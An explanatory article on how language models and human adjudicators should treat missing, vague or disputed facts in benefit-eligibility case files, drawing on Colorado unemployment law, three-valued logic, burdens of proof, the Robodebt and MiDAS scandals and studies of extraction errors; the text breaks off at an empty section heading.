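# How Language Models Should Apply Eligibility Rules to Ambiguous Case Files

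## The task and the four possible responses to an unclear fact

Governments and insurers use written rules, called eligibility rules, to decide whether to grant many benefits, including unemployment pay, disability pensions, food assistance and insurance payouts. Each requirement in a rule is a condition, such as having earned a minimum amount over the past year and a half. An official called an adjudicator compares the rule with the case file, which is the collection of statements, forms, letters and notes about the claim. The adjudicator then makes a determination, which is the decision that the person is eligible or ineligible.

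Some agencies are now trying out language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on parts of this work. A model can process a rambling letter and a statute together, which earlier software handled badly. But case files are often incomplete. Applicants may not know which facts matter in law, and an employer may write only "misconduct". Each condition may therefore be met, not met or unknown. The practical question is when a model may decide a case despite an unknown condition, and when it should leave the decision open.

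### The path of an unemployment claim

Unemployment insurance in the United States temporarily pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Federal law sets the broad requirements, and each state runs its own scheme. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's state agency on a trial of model-drafted questions. According to their paper, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, a claim in Colorado begins with the worker's account of how and why the job ended. The adjudicator then looks mainly at whether the worker was at fault and whether they earned enough, which the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment puts at $2,500 over the past 18 months.

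The agency also notifies the employer, who has seven calendar days to respond under Section 8-74-102 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. If the employer confirms a layoff, there is little left to find out. If the employer replies that it fired the worker for cause, or that the worker quit without good reason, the adjudicator starts fact-finding by questioning one or both sides. The statute requires the adjudicator, whom it calls a "deputy", to promptly seek the necessary information whenever the information available is "not clearly adequate to substantiate a decision".

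The U.S. Department of Labor's *Claim Determination Standards Designed to Meet Department of Labor Criteria* (2005) requires the agency to take the initiative in finding facts rather than pass that job to the claimant or the employer. If another source contradicts the claimant on something essential, the agency has to tell the claimant and allow a reply. It must also collect evidentiary facts (the worker destroyed a machine) rather than conclusions (the employer discharged the worker for misconduct). The investigation must be complete enough to give reasonable assurance that the decision follows the law, but the standards warn against one so exhaustive that it delays payment. Anyone who builds a system to read these files has to meet both requirements.

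Fact-finding can take weeks, and the Colorado agency tells applicants to expect a decision in four to six weeks. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, links improper denials to incomplete wage and separation reports and to confusing questionnaires. In *Aragon v ICAO* (2025), a deputy had found a man ineligible because he did not answer a request for information in time. He also appealed late, and the Colorado Court of Appeals let the dismissal of his appeal stand.

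The deputy's written decision must state findings of fact, conclusions of law and an order. Either side then has 20 calendar days to appeal, and under the Code of Colorado Regulations any written statement of disagreement counts as an appeal. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Colorado Employment Security Act 2021* (2021), a reprint of the statute, describes the later stages. A hearing officer takes testimony and decides the case afresh. A panel of the state's Industrial Claim Appeals Office can review that decision on the existing record, and the next appeal is to the state court of appeals. If the agency has paid benefits in the meantime and the final decision goes against the worker, it must recover the money.

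The eligibility decision can change more than once as a case proceeds. In *Delgado v ICAO* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2026), a deputy refused benefits to a man who had resigned. A hearing officer granted them after a hearing the employer did not attend, then refused them after a second hearing the employer had requested. The panel sent the case back for further findings.

An unresolved fact can also pass through every stage without anyone asking about it. In *Caldwell v. ICAO* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2026), an employer dismissed a shipping worker over time-card violations when he returned from medical leave. The deputy, the hearing officer and the panel all ruled against him. The questionnaires in his file purported to be his, and one admitted that he "stole time", but they bore the signature of the employer's owner. The hearing officer never asked why. The court set the denial aside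 and ordered a finding on who had filled in the forms, without saying who should win.

Federal and state reviewers audit a random sample of determinations each quarter and score each one out of 100. Correct use of law and policy earns 45 points. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Glossary* for these reviews, the reviewer marks that item "questionable", worth 30 points, when necessary facts are missing from the claimant's or the employer's side, even if the outcome later proves right.

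### The pay-cut case

The running example comes from *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models and Colorado unemployment claims. An employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour and says the cut is permanent because of budget constraints. The worker quits within a week of the cut taking effect. The usual rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38 an hour. The question is whether the worker is eligible for unemployment benefits.

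Workers who quit can still receive unemployment benefits in Colorado. The Employment Security Act grants a full award to a worker who leaves over an "unreasonable reduction" in the rate of pay. Under the Act, the agency is to consider whether the cut applied to everyone in similar work or to this worker alone, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether colleagues agreed to the same cut. The list is open-ended. In 1986, the Colorado Court of Appeals found a pay cut unreasonable because the employer had never warned the worker about the poor performance that prompted it, a factor the statute does not mention.

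The worker has a decent argument. The cut is about 29 percent, and the new rate is $7 below the bottom of the local range. The employer's budget trouble somewhat weakens that argument, and it is unknown whether colleagues took the same cut. Deciding whether "unreasonable" applies therefore requires judgment based on incomplete facts.

The worker must also have objected to the new pay and not accepted the changed terms. Afane and colleagues take this condition from the state's guidance for adjudicators, not from the statute's paragraph on pay cuts. The file doesn't show whether the worker met it. The worker may have protested on the first day, or may have worked several shifts at $25, said nothing and left.

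The objection is presumably something the worker said or did before leaving, not the resignation itself. The guidance applies this condition to people who have quit, so if quitting counted as an objection, all of them would meet the condition and it would be redundant. If the cut was unreasonable, the award on this ground depends on whether the worker objected before leaving. The objection is therefore a material fact, meaning one that could change the determination, given everything else in the file. As the file stands, the correct result is "undetermined" rather than "eligible" or "ineligible".

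### Three defects and four responses

A fact can be unclear because it is absent, loosely stated, or disputed. In the pay-cut case, the objection is absent because nobody mentions one. If the worker had written, "I wasn't happy about the new rate and my manager knew it," the fact would be loosely stated, because being unhappy, even visibly, may or may not amount to objecting. If the worker described protesting to the manager on the day of the announcement, and the employer replied that the worker took the news without complaint, both statements would be clear but the fact would be disputed. More information might help in any of these cases, but an absent fact calls for a question, a loosely stated one for interpretation or a sharper question, and a disputed one for some way of weighing the two accounts.

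Whoever reads the file, person or program, can respond in four ways.

Guessing means deciding a case by silently assuming a value for an unknown material fact. A reader might reason that anyone who quits so quickly must have objected, and approve the claim, or might take the file's silence to mean that there was no objection, and deny it. A wrongful denial deprives a worker who qualifies of income while they are out of a job, and a wrongful approval costs the agency money that it may later demand back from a worker who did not qualify.

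An adjudicator can sometimes go beyond the written words without guessing. The Labor Department's glossary allows for information inferred from documents already in the file or from common knowledge. In the pay-cut case, an adjudicator can safely infer that the worker knew about the cut, but not that the worker objected to it, because everything in the file fits either answer equally well.

Asking means requesting the unknown fact from someone who may know it. Here that could be a single question to the worker: "Before you quit, did you tell your employer that you did not accept the new rate, and if so, when and how?" While the question is open, the worker goes longer without income and the office has to chase a reply. If no reply comes, the worker may lose the whole claim.

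A model flags an unclear fact by giving a provisional answer and stating which fact is in doubt and how it affects the answer. A flagged answer might read: "The worker is probably eligible if they objected before quitting. The file does not show an objection, and without one the claim fails on this ground." The adjudicator has to spend time checking the fact, and the worker is harmed if a hurried adjudicator signs the provisional answer without reading the rest.

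Deferring means giving no answer and leaving the decision to a human adjudicator, who must then work through the whole case while the worker waits.

Asking, flagging and deferring all keep the gap visible, and a system can combine them, for instance by drafting the question and handing it over with the file. Guessing hides the gap, because the person who receives the determination sees a decision with reasons and has no particular reason to look for an assumption behind it.

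### Why incomplete files are hard for a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The basic procedure still allows it to write "eligible" without a fact to support every condition. From the pay-cut file, a model could write that the claimant "made a prompt objection by resigning within a week" or, just as easily, that the claimant "accepted the new rate by continuing to work". The file supports neither statement, although both read like findings of fact.

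Human adjudicators can make the same mistake, but early legal expert systems differed more sharply from language models. These systems encoded statutes as decision trees, with a separate place for each fact, and Afane and colleagues note that such a system deferred when a required fact was unavailable. A language model's answer is fluent and confident whether or not the evidence supports it, a tendency Afane and colleagues call presumptuousness.

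The model's response also depends on the prompt, the text that a user or a program gives it. Here the prompt usually contains instructions, the case file and a question. Small choices of wording can push the model toward a guess. In one baseline prompt, Afane and colleagues told the model that it was an expert on Colorado unemployment law and should "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". They did not mention that the facts might not allow a determination. A new employee given the same instruction might well feel obliged to make one anyway.

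The rules usually reach the model through retrieval, a search step that finds relevant passages in statutes, regulations and guidance and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without retrieval, the model has only what it absorbed in training, which may be out of date or may never have included the rule. In the pay-cut case, retrieval from the statute alone could miss the objection condition, and the model would then have no reason to notice that the file contains nothing about an objection. Adding the guidance to the prompt supplies the condition, but no search of rule texts will show what the worker said to the manager.

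Standard benchmarks have done little to expose the problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, used to score and compare models. According to Afane and colleagues, the established legal benchmarks, including LegalBench (a broad collection of legal-reasoning tasks) and SARA (questions on US tax law), are all built on the assumption that each question contains enough information to settle its answer. A model therefore loses no points for never replying that more facts are needed. To measure how often models guess, Afane and colleagues had to write their own benchmark, in which they deliberately left material facts out of more than half the cases.

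## Whether a missing fact matters, and who bears the risk of it

The file in the pay-cut case omits whether the worker objected, which is a material fact. It also omits the manager's name and the worker's age, but nobody needs to ask about those. Logic can be used to determine fairly exactly which missing facts matter. If a material fact is missing and nobody can supply it, the law has to settle the outcome, because each benefit program has its own rules on who loses when a fact stays unknown.

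### Met, not met or unknown

Ordinary logic gives every statement one of two values, true or false. A program built on it has to store one of them for each condition even when the fact is missing, and a blank box often ends up as "false". Three-valued logic adds "unknown". The version that suits case files comes from the American logician Stephen Kleene, who introduced it in 1938 to reason about calculations that might never produce an answer. In this system, "unknown" describes the reader's information. The worker either objected or didn't, but the file doesn't show which.

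Kleene's values for two conditions joined by "and" or "or" are as follows (the order of A and B makes no difference):

| Condition A | Condition B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | met | met |
| met | not met | not met | met |
| met | unknown | unknown | met |
| not met | not met | not met | not met |
| not met | unknown | not met | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

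Negating a condition swaps "met" and "not met" but leaves "unknown" unchanged. If nobody knows whether the worker objected, the condition "the worker did not object" is also unknown.

Many eligibility rules join their conditions with "and", so one condition that is clearly not met settles the case, even if other facts are missing. Suppose the worker in the pay-cut case had earned only $1,900 over the past 18 months, against Colorado's minimum of $2,500. The claim would fail, and asking about the objection would only delay the decision. When "or" joins the conditions, meeting one is enough. Colorado's Act lists several grounds for a full award, including hazardous working conditions. If the file proved one of those, the worker would qualify even if the objection remained unknown. The rule as a whole therefore has three possible results (eligible, ineligible and undetermined), and a Korean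 benchmark on drug reimbursement also allows three outcomes.

If a program stops at the first "not met", that finding needs to be reliable. The $1,900 might come from an incomplete wage report. If the worker later corrects the wage record on appeal, nobody will have asked about the objection while memories were fresh. An office might reasonably ask about it anyway when the finding that would defeat the claim seems doubtful.

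SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses Kleene's tables and treats any comparison with a missing entry as "unknown". A query for people with an income of at most $1,800 leaves out everyone whose income is blank, but a validity check that blocks incomes above $1,800 lets the blank ones through. The same missing number can therefore count as a "no" or a "yes" depending on which command the programmer used, and quite possibly nobody intended that result.

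### Trying every possible value

Kleene's tables are sometimes too cautious. Suppose an invented benefit has a monthly income limit of $2,400 for households with a child under six and $1,800 for those without one. A family has a monthly income of $1,500, and the file doesn't show whether it has a child under six.

In full, the rule is (young child and income at most $2,400) or (no young child and income at most $1,800). The family meets both income conditions, but "young child" and "no young child" are both unknown. "Unknown and met" gives unknown, so both brackets are unknown. "Unknown or unknown" is also unknown, so a program that used only the tables would send the family a question.

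The question would be pointless. With a young child, the family qualifies under the higher limit, and without one it qualifies under the lower limit. The tables miss this because they treat the two brackets as separate unknowns, when in fact exactly one of "young child" and "no young child" must be true. Different incomes give different results:

| Monthly income | With a young child | Without one | Kleene's tables | Trying both values |
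|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | eligible | eligible | unknown | eligible |
| $2,000 | eligible | ineligible | unknown | undetermined |
| $2,600 | ineligible | ineligible | not met | ineligible |

Only at $2,000 is the child a material fact.

The stricter test generalises the last column. The rule is a function f that takes the known facts k and the unknown facts u and returns "eligible" or "ineligible". The outcome is fixed if f(k, u) is the same for every u that the file leaves possible. A single unknown fact is material if changing it alone changes the outcome for at least one possible setting of the other unknowns. In the pay-cut case, the objection is material because it decides the claim if the cut was unreasonable and no other ground applies, even though it makes no difference if the cut was reasonable.

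If two ways of filling the gaps lead to different outcomes, at least one of the missing facts must be material, provided the facts can vary independently. Changing one fact at a time, from the first set of values to the second, will reveal one. The outcome must change at some step, and the fact changed at that step is material, which gives a program a specific fact to ask about.

Trying every value can take a lot of computation, because ten unknown yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. An unknown amount doesn't require trying every possible figure, because only the cut-offs matter. In the invented benefit, an unknown income needs just three trials: one at or below $1,800, one between the two limits and one above $2,400. A program can also run Kleene's tables first. When they give "met" or "not met", that answer is always right, so the longer test is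 necessary only when they give "unknown".

The test depends on having the right rule and the right list of possible values. Trying values can't reveal a condition missing from the rule. A standard such as "unreasonable" involves an open-ended set of considerations, so it doesn't come with a list of values to try. The designer also has to decide what counts as a change in outcome. If families with young children receive larger payments, whether a family has a young child doesn't affect eligibility at $1,500 but does affect the payment amount.

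American law contains a version of this test. Agencies that run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, compare the income applicants report with electronic records such as wage data, and the two figures often differ. Under the federal regulation *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals* (eCFR), the figures are "reasonably compatible" if both are above the limit or both are at or below it. The agency must then use that information to decide, without demanding more documents. If the limit is $1,800, an applicant who reports $1,400 and appears in the wage data at $1,650 meets the income condition. If the wage data shows $1,950, the two figures are on opposite sides of the limit, and the agency has to ask for more information.

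This shortcut tries only two figures, and both could be wrong, for instance because the applicant has a cash job that appears in neither. The drafters evidently preferred that risk to asking every applicant with a small mismatch for payslips. That seems sensible to me only where small mismatches are common and hidden jobs are rare.

### Who loses when nobody can find the fact

Some material facts stay unknown after everyone has looked, because the employer has closed, the doctor has retired, or the worker can't remember what they told the manager. The agency still has to decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the fact isn't proved. In most American states, a worker who quit has to show a good reason for leaving, while an employer who fired someone has to show misconduct. If the file contains no evidence of the reason, the worker who quit loses and the worker who was fired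 wins.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be, so the same sparse file could meet one standard and fail another. American benefit cases usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means the fact is more likely than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Congress made an exception for veterans in section 5107 of Title 38 of the U.S. Code, which gives the claimant the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against is roughly equal. German social courts generally require more than a preponderance. They must be convinced to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt.

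A presumption lets a known fact stand in for an unknown one. If someone has been missing for seven years without explanation, the US Social Security Administration presumes the person is dead unless evidence shows otherwise, so a widow can claim benefits without a death certificate. This resembles gap-filling, but lawmakers chose the inference in advance, it applies to everyone, and the other side can rebut it.

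Most benefit programs also require the agency to investigate before it relies on any of these defaults. For the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid program formerly called food stamps, the U.S. Code requires agencies to verify a household's income, but to verify its size only if the size is "questionable". An agency can therefore normally accept an applicant's word that four people live in the home, but it must check their claim to earn $1,200 a month.

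Under Section 273.2 of the eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, information is questionable when it conflicts with the applicant's other statements or with something the agency has received. The household is mainly responsible for producing documents, but the agency must help if the household is cooperating. The agency can also call a "collateral contact", someone outside the household, such as a landlord, who can confirm its circumstances. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the same section requires a warning on application forms that agencies may use such contacts to follow up on discrepancies in electronic income records.

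The agency's response depends on why the proof is missing. If the household refuses to cooperate, the agency denies the application. If it is unclear whether the household refused or didn't manage to provide the proof, the agency has to offer help instead of denying the application at that point. If an employer won't confirm the income and no other source is available, the caseworker estimates it from the best available information and is open about doing so.

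Medicaid's rules go further toward accepting the applicant's word. When documents don't exist or aren't reasonably available, as may happen to someone who is homeless or has fled domestic violence, the agency must allow self-attestation case by case. The exception is where federal law specifically requires documents, as it can for citizenship. For programs that help people pay their Medicare costs, agencies must accept applicants' statements about interest and dividend income unless they hold conflicting information. They may check these statements after approving the claim, but must then allow at least 90 days for any documents they request. An agency may not deny or cut benefits based on a data match without first seeking more information from the person.

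Under section 404.1512 of the Social Security disability regulations, claimants have to prove that they are disabled. But before finding against them, the agency must develop their medical history, normally for at least the 12 months before the application, and make "every reasonable effort" to help them get the records. The regulation defines this effort as an initial request to the doctor or hospital and one follow-up between 10 and 20 days later. The agency can also arrange a medical examination. If the evidence is still insufficient, the agency decides based on what it has, and often denies the claim.

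In Social Security disability claims, once a claimant has shown that they can't do their past work, the agency is responsible for providing evidence that other suitable jobs exist in significant numbers. Missing medical records therefore tend to hurt the claimant, while missing evidence about jobs hurts the agency. At hearings, the judge is supposed to look for evidence on both sides. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four justices of the US Supreme Court described the judge's task as investigating the facts and developing the arguments both for and against benefits.

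Section 20 of Book X of the German Social Code requires the authority to establish the facts on its own initiative and to consider everything relevant, including whatever favors the claimant. It isn't bound by what the parties allege or the evidence they offer. Claimants have a duty to cooperate, and under section 66 of Book I the authority may withhold a benefit if their failure to cooperate makes the investigation considerably harder. But it must first warn them in writing and set a reasonable deadline. The burden of proof applies only once the investigation is exhausted. An unproved fact then generally counts against whoever would have gained from it, whether that is a claimant who wants a new benefit or an authority that wants to take one back.

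Section 31a of Book X requires an authority that automates a decision to take account of relevant facts the person has supplied that the automatic process would not pick up. For example, a claimant who explains an odd payment in a covering letter should not lose the claim because the form had no box for the explanation.

A missing fact can lawfully lead to denial, approval or further inquiry, and a language model can't determine which from the file alone. Whoever builds the system has to specify three things for each condition: who must prove it, what the agency must do to find out, and what happens if the agency still can't establish it. In the pay-cut case, a worker who replies that they never objected, or can't say whether they did, may well lose on that ground. A model that denies the claim before anyone has asked the worker reaches the same result without the inquiry that would make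 the denial lawful.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme treated a yearly total as proof of what people had earned in particular fortnights. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink, began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures from employers. According to the Australian Computer Society, the system divided the yearly income by 26, compared the result with what the person had reported, and automatically raised a debt if the two didn't match.

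Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so the tax office has a total of 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaging that over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but comparing those reports with the average makes it look as though they hid $1,000 every fortnight.

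Suppose a simplified benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. The person received $600 for each of 13 fortnights, or $7,800, and was entitled to all of it. At an income of $1,000 a fortnight, the benefit would fall by $450 to $150, for a total of $1,950. The system therefore calculates a debt of $5,850, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging would give the right answer for someone who really did earn $1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it. The annual total of $26,000 fits that person and the honest one equally well, so the dates of the work are material, and the correct result can't be determined until someone establishes them. The errors also don't cancel out over many cases, because people tend to claim benefits in the months when they earn least, so their yearly average usually exceeds what they earned while claiming. Peter Whiteford,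 a social-policy researcher who gave expert evidence to the later inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that the method effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. He singled out students as a group it suited poorly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Centrelink had used averages before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the inquiry's report as quoted in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the average, which LSJ describes as shifting the onus from Centrelink to the recipients. Someone who ignored the letter, never received it, or no longer had payslips from five years earlier could end up with a debt by default. The law required the department to be satisfied that the person had been overpaid in the fortnight in question, and an annual figure couldn't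 establish that.

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government kept it going until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not support the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, the recipient who brought the case. ACS puts the number of people who received debt notices at 526,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, presumably fewer because not everyone with a notice paid. A $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

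A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, its head, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* summarises the core finding that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

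The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that where government automates decisions, there should be a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends that the agency generally not recover a debt while the person disputes it. That would at least have stopped the agency from taking people's money based on a default assumption before anyone had checked the missing fact.

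### MiDAS

Two years before Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same inference and drew a harsher conclusion from it. In October 2013, it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency laid off a third of its staff around the same time, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. MiDAS checked the records of current claimants and people who had claimed in the previous six years for discrepancies between their reports and other data.

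MiDAS created some discrepancies by spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If someone earned $800 a week for six weeks and then lost their job, MiDAS treated the $4,800 as about $369 in each of the 13 weeks. They would seem to have concealed earnings in the seven weeks when they had none.

Discrepancies could also come from innocent reporting habits. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

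When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and "Why did you believe you were entitled to benefits?", according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* (2022). Claimants had ten days to answer. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, and Gilman reports that the agency sent no email or letter to notify them. If a claimant did not answer, MiDAS entered a finding of fraud.

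Fraud required both an overpayment and an intention to deceive. A discrepancy is at best weak evidence of an overpayment, and it shows almost nothing about intent. MiDAS inferred intent when someone didn't reply to the questionnaire, but a person who never saw it would fail to reply whether they were honest or not. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency collected them by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. Some details of this process are allegations in a lawsuit that the federal appeals court had to assume were true at that stage, but the agency's own later reviews confirm the averaging and the automatic decisions.

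Those reviews are also the source of several numbers that writers often mix up:

| Cases reviewed | Number of cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Final count, 2017: decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, 2017: started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final count, 2017: all cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

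The 2016 figures come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 2017 figures, except the total number of reversals, come from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a release from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body. The total number of reversals comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

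The "20,000" in many accounts is the 20,965 findings that the first review rejected. The 93 percent applies only to that batch, and the rate for all computer-only cases was 85 percent. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), "about 40,000" is the number of people in all the cases then under review, including those whose fraud findings stood. The final count raised that number to 49,910. But Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The 43,928 reversals are of findings, not people, and one person could have several.

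Sources disagree about who conducted the first review. Michigan Building Trades describes it as the unemployment agency's own work with the U.S. Department of Labor, but a federal appeals court credited it to the state's Auditor General, and later rulings repeated that.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The May 2017 progress report breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. By then the agency was reversing such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. In another 15 percent, staff reached the claimant and got new information. In 7.5 percent,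 the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators caught some of the errors, though the cases sent to them may have been stronger to begin with. It also shows that a human check can do little when the person uses the same default as the computer. An investigator who accepted averaged wages as evidence would confirm the computer's false discrepancy.

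Michigan stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Lillian Scott's case shows why the reviews alone could not undo the damage. On a single day in May 2014, the agency issued four notices against her under four case numbers. In one, it stated that she had "intentionally misled and/or concealed information" but not what she had concealed. She testified that she never received the notices and learned of the accusation only when she called the agency in 2016. By then, the deadline for challenging it had passed. The agency reviewed her case in 2017 and left the finding in place.

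In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that a fraud notice violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because it gave its recipient no reasons she could answer. Nine years after the notice, the court gave her 30 days to apply for a review of whether she had committed fraud.

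## Turning a narrative into facts the rule can use

Testing whether a missing fact matters requires a list of facts, but a case file is mostly prose. Turning that prose into a list is called extraction. Language models are well suited to it because a claimant may describe the deciding event partway through the file, in words that appear nowhere in the statute. But extraction mistakes are hard to notice later, since whoever applies the rule may work only from the list.

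### From the conditions to the file

The reader, who may be a person or a model, first lists every condition of the rule, including any that appears only in guidance. The reader then breaks each condition into things that somebody could have seen, heard or written down. For example, "unreasonable reduction" is a conclusion, so the reader looks for the old pay rate, the new pay rate and the employer's reason. For each item, the reader searches the whole file and records a value, the exact words that support it, who said them and when. If the search finds nothing, the reader records that the file doesn't include the item instead of leaving a blank.

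Suppose the file in the pay-cut case consists of the worker's claim form, the employer's reply and a local wage survey. With invented dates and wording, the result might look like this:

| Fact needed | Value | Supporting words | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cut | $35 to $25 an hour | "My pay went from $35 to $25 on March 2" | Worker, claim form, March 9 |
| Reason for the cut | Budget; permanent | "a permanent change due to budget constraints" | Employer, reply, March 13 |
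| Date of leaving | March 6 | "My last day was March 6" | Worker, claim form, March 9 |
| Usual local rate | $32 to $38 an hour | "$32 to $38" | Wage survey, January |
| Same cut for colleagues | File silent | None | No mention in either statement |
| Objection before quitting | File silent | None | No mention in either statement |

The record needs both the date of a statement and the date of the event it describes. If the worker wrote "about $25", the table should keep the "about", and if the two sides disagree, it should keep both versions.

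*Development of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Desmet, Porcino and colleagues, 2020) describes a project by the US Social Security Administration and the National Institutes of Health to find statements about mobility in medical records. The disability programs received two to three million applications a year, often with hundreds of pages of records each. Experts marked every statement about mobility in 400 physical-therapy notes, and the team trained models to find similar statements. Other models labelled each activity "able", "unable", "unclear" or "none". Their F1 score, which falls when a system misses real cases or reports false ones, was 88 percent for "able" but only 69 percent for "unable", which had fewer examples to learn from. A current language model can start from a plain-English instruction instead of 400 marked-up notes, but it still has to distinguish "unable" from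 "unclear".

### How extraction goes wrong

The simplest error is omission. If one line of a three-page claim form reads "told Dana Monday I wasn't doing it for $25", and the model misses it, the table will wrongly show that the worker didn't supply that fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86.3 percent of errors.

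Invented facts are rarer and more alarming. A model might record that the worker "objected by email" when the file contains no email. Fox and colleagues also describe an audit of three commercial products that write up medical consultations. Two of the products recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls.

A model can also attach a real fact to the wrong person. If the form records that two drivers told the boss they wouldn't accept the new rate, the objection is theirs, not the claimant's. Martin, Feng and Peng (2026), in *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, tested models on reports that US investigators write about suicides. For each of 25 circumstances, the models had to identify whether it was present in each of 200 sampled narratives. "Household substance abuse" counts only if the victim was a child and someone else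 in the same home used the substance. Given only the category's name, GPT-5.2 tended to count any mention of drugs or alcohol, and its F1 score was 0.309 out of 1. With the full coding rules it scored 0.812, although the uncertainty range is wide (0.63 to 0.92) because the category is rare.

Across all 25 circumstances, the full rules raised the average score only from 0.855 to 0.883, and they lowered some scores. Martin and colleagues suspect that the model read the manual's examples too narrowly and rejected valid cases that didn't resemble them. Definitions seem to help most where a condition's official meaning differs from its ordinary one, which could well be true of "objected".

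Dates cause similar problems. "I told my manager I wouldn't accept it" doesn't help the worker if it refers to a shift change in January. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives two medical examples involving JEV, a model that chooses among fixed answers and writes no text. In one, JEV counted an abnormal blood result as a disorder, although a later entry marked the result as probably wrong. In the other, JEV answered that there wasn't enough information about the timing of a patient's symptoms, although the notes placed them several days before admission.

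The same study measured how often models treat missing information as a "no". He and colleagues gave JEV and Qwen Flash, a low-cost language model, patient records and questions like those that decide whether someone can join a clinical trial. Both models could answer "insufficient" when the record didn't settle the question. In one set of 322 questions about hospital notes, "insufficient" was the correct answer to 142. Qwen, with its step-by-step thinking turned off, gave that answer to 9.9 percent of the 142 and answered "not met" to about three quarters. JEV correctly answered "insufficient" to 56.3 percent. One of the questions was whether a patient had had visual symptoms before admission. The note described only a current neurological examination, but Qwen answered that the patient hadn't had the symptoms.

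JEV's advantage comes partly from answering "insufficient" more readily. On a second set, made up largely of synthetic patient summaries, it recognised 67.5 percent of the insufficient cases, compared with Qwen's 49 percent, when each model received all the questions about a patient together. But JEV also answered "insufficient" to 80 of the 495 questions that the record did settle, while Qwen did so for 25. In a benefits office, each of these errors could lead to a needless letter to a claimant. With thinking turned on, Qwen answered 19 more questions correctly on this set, but it correctly answered "insufficient" six fewer times. A stronger model might do better at both, but these results give no reason to assume that a more accurate model will also be better at noticing when the record lacks the answer.

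### What silence means to a clinician and to an administrator

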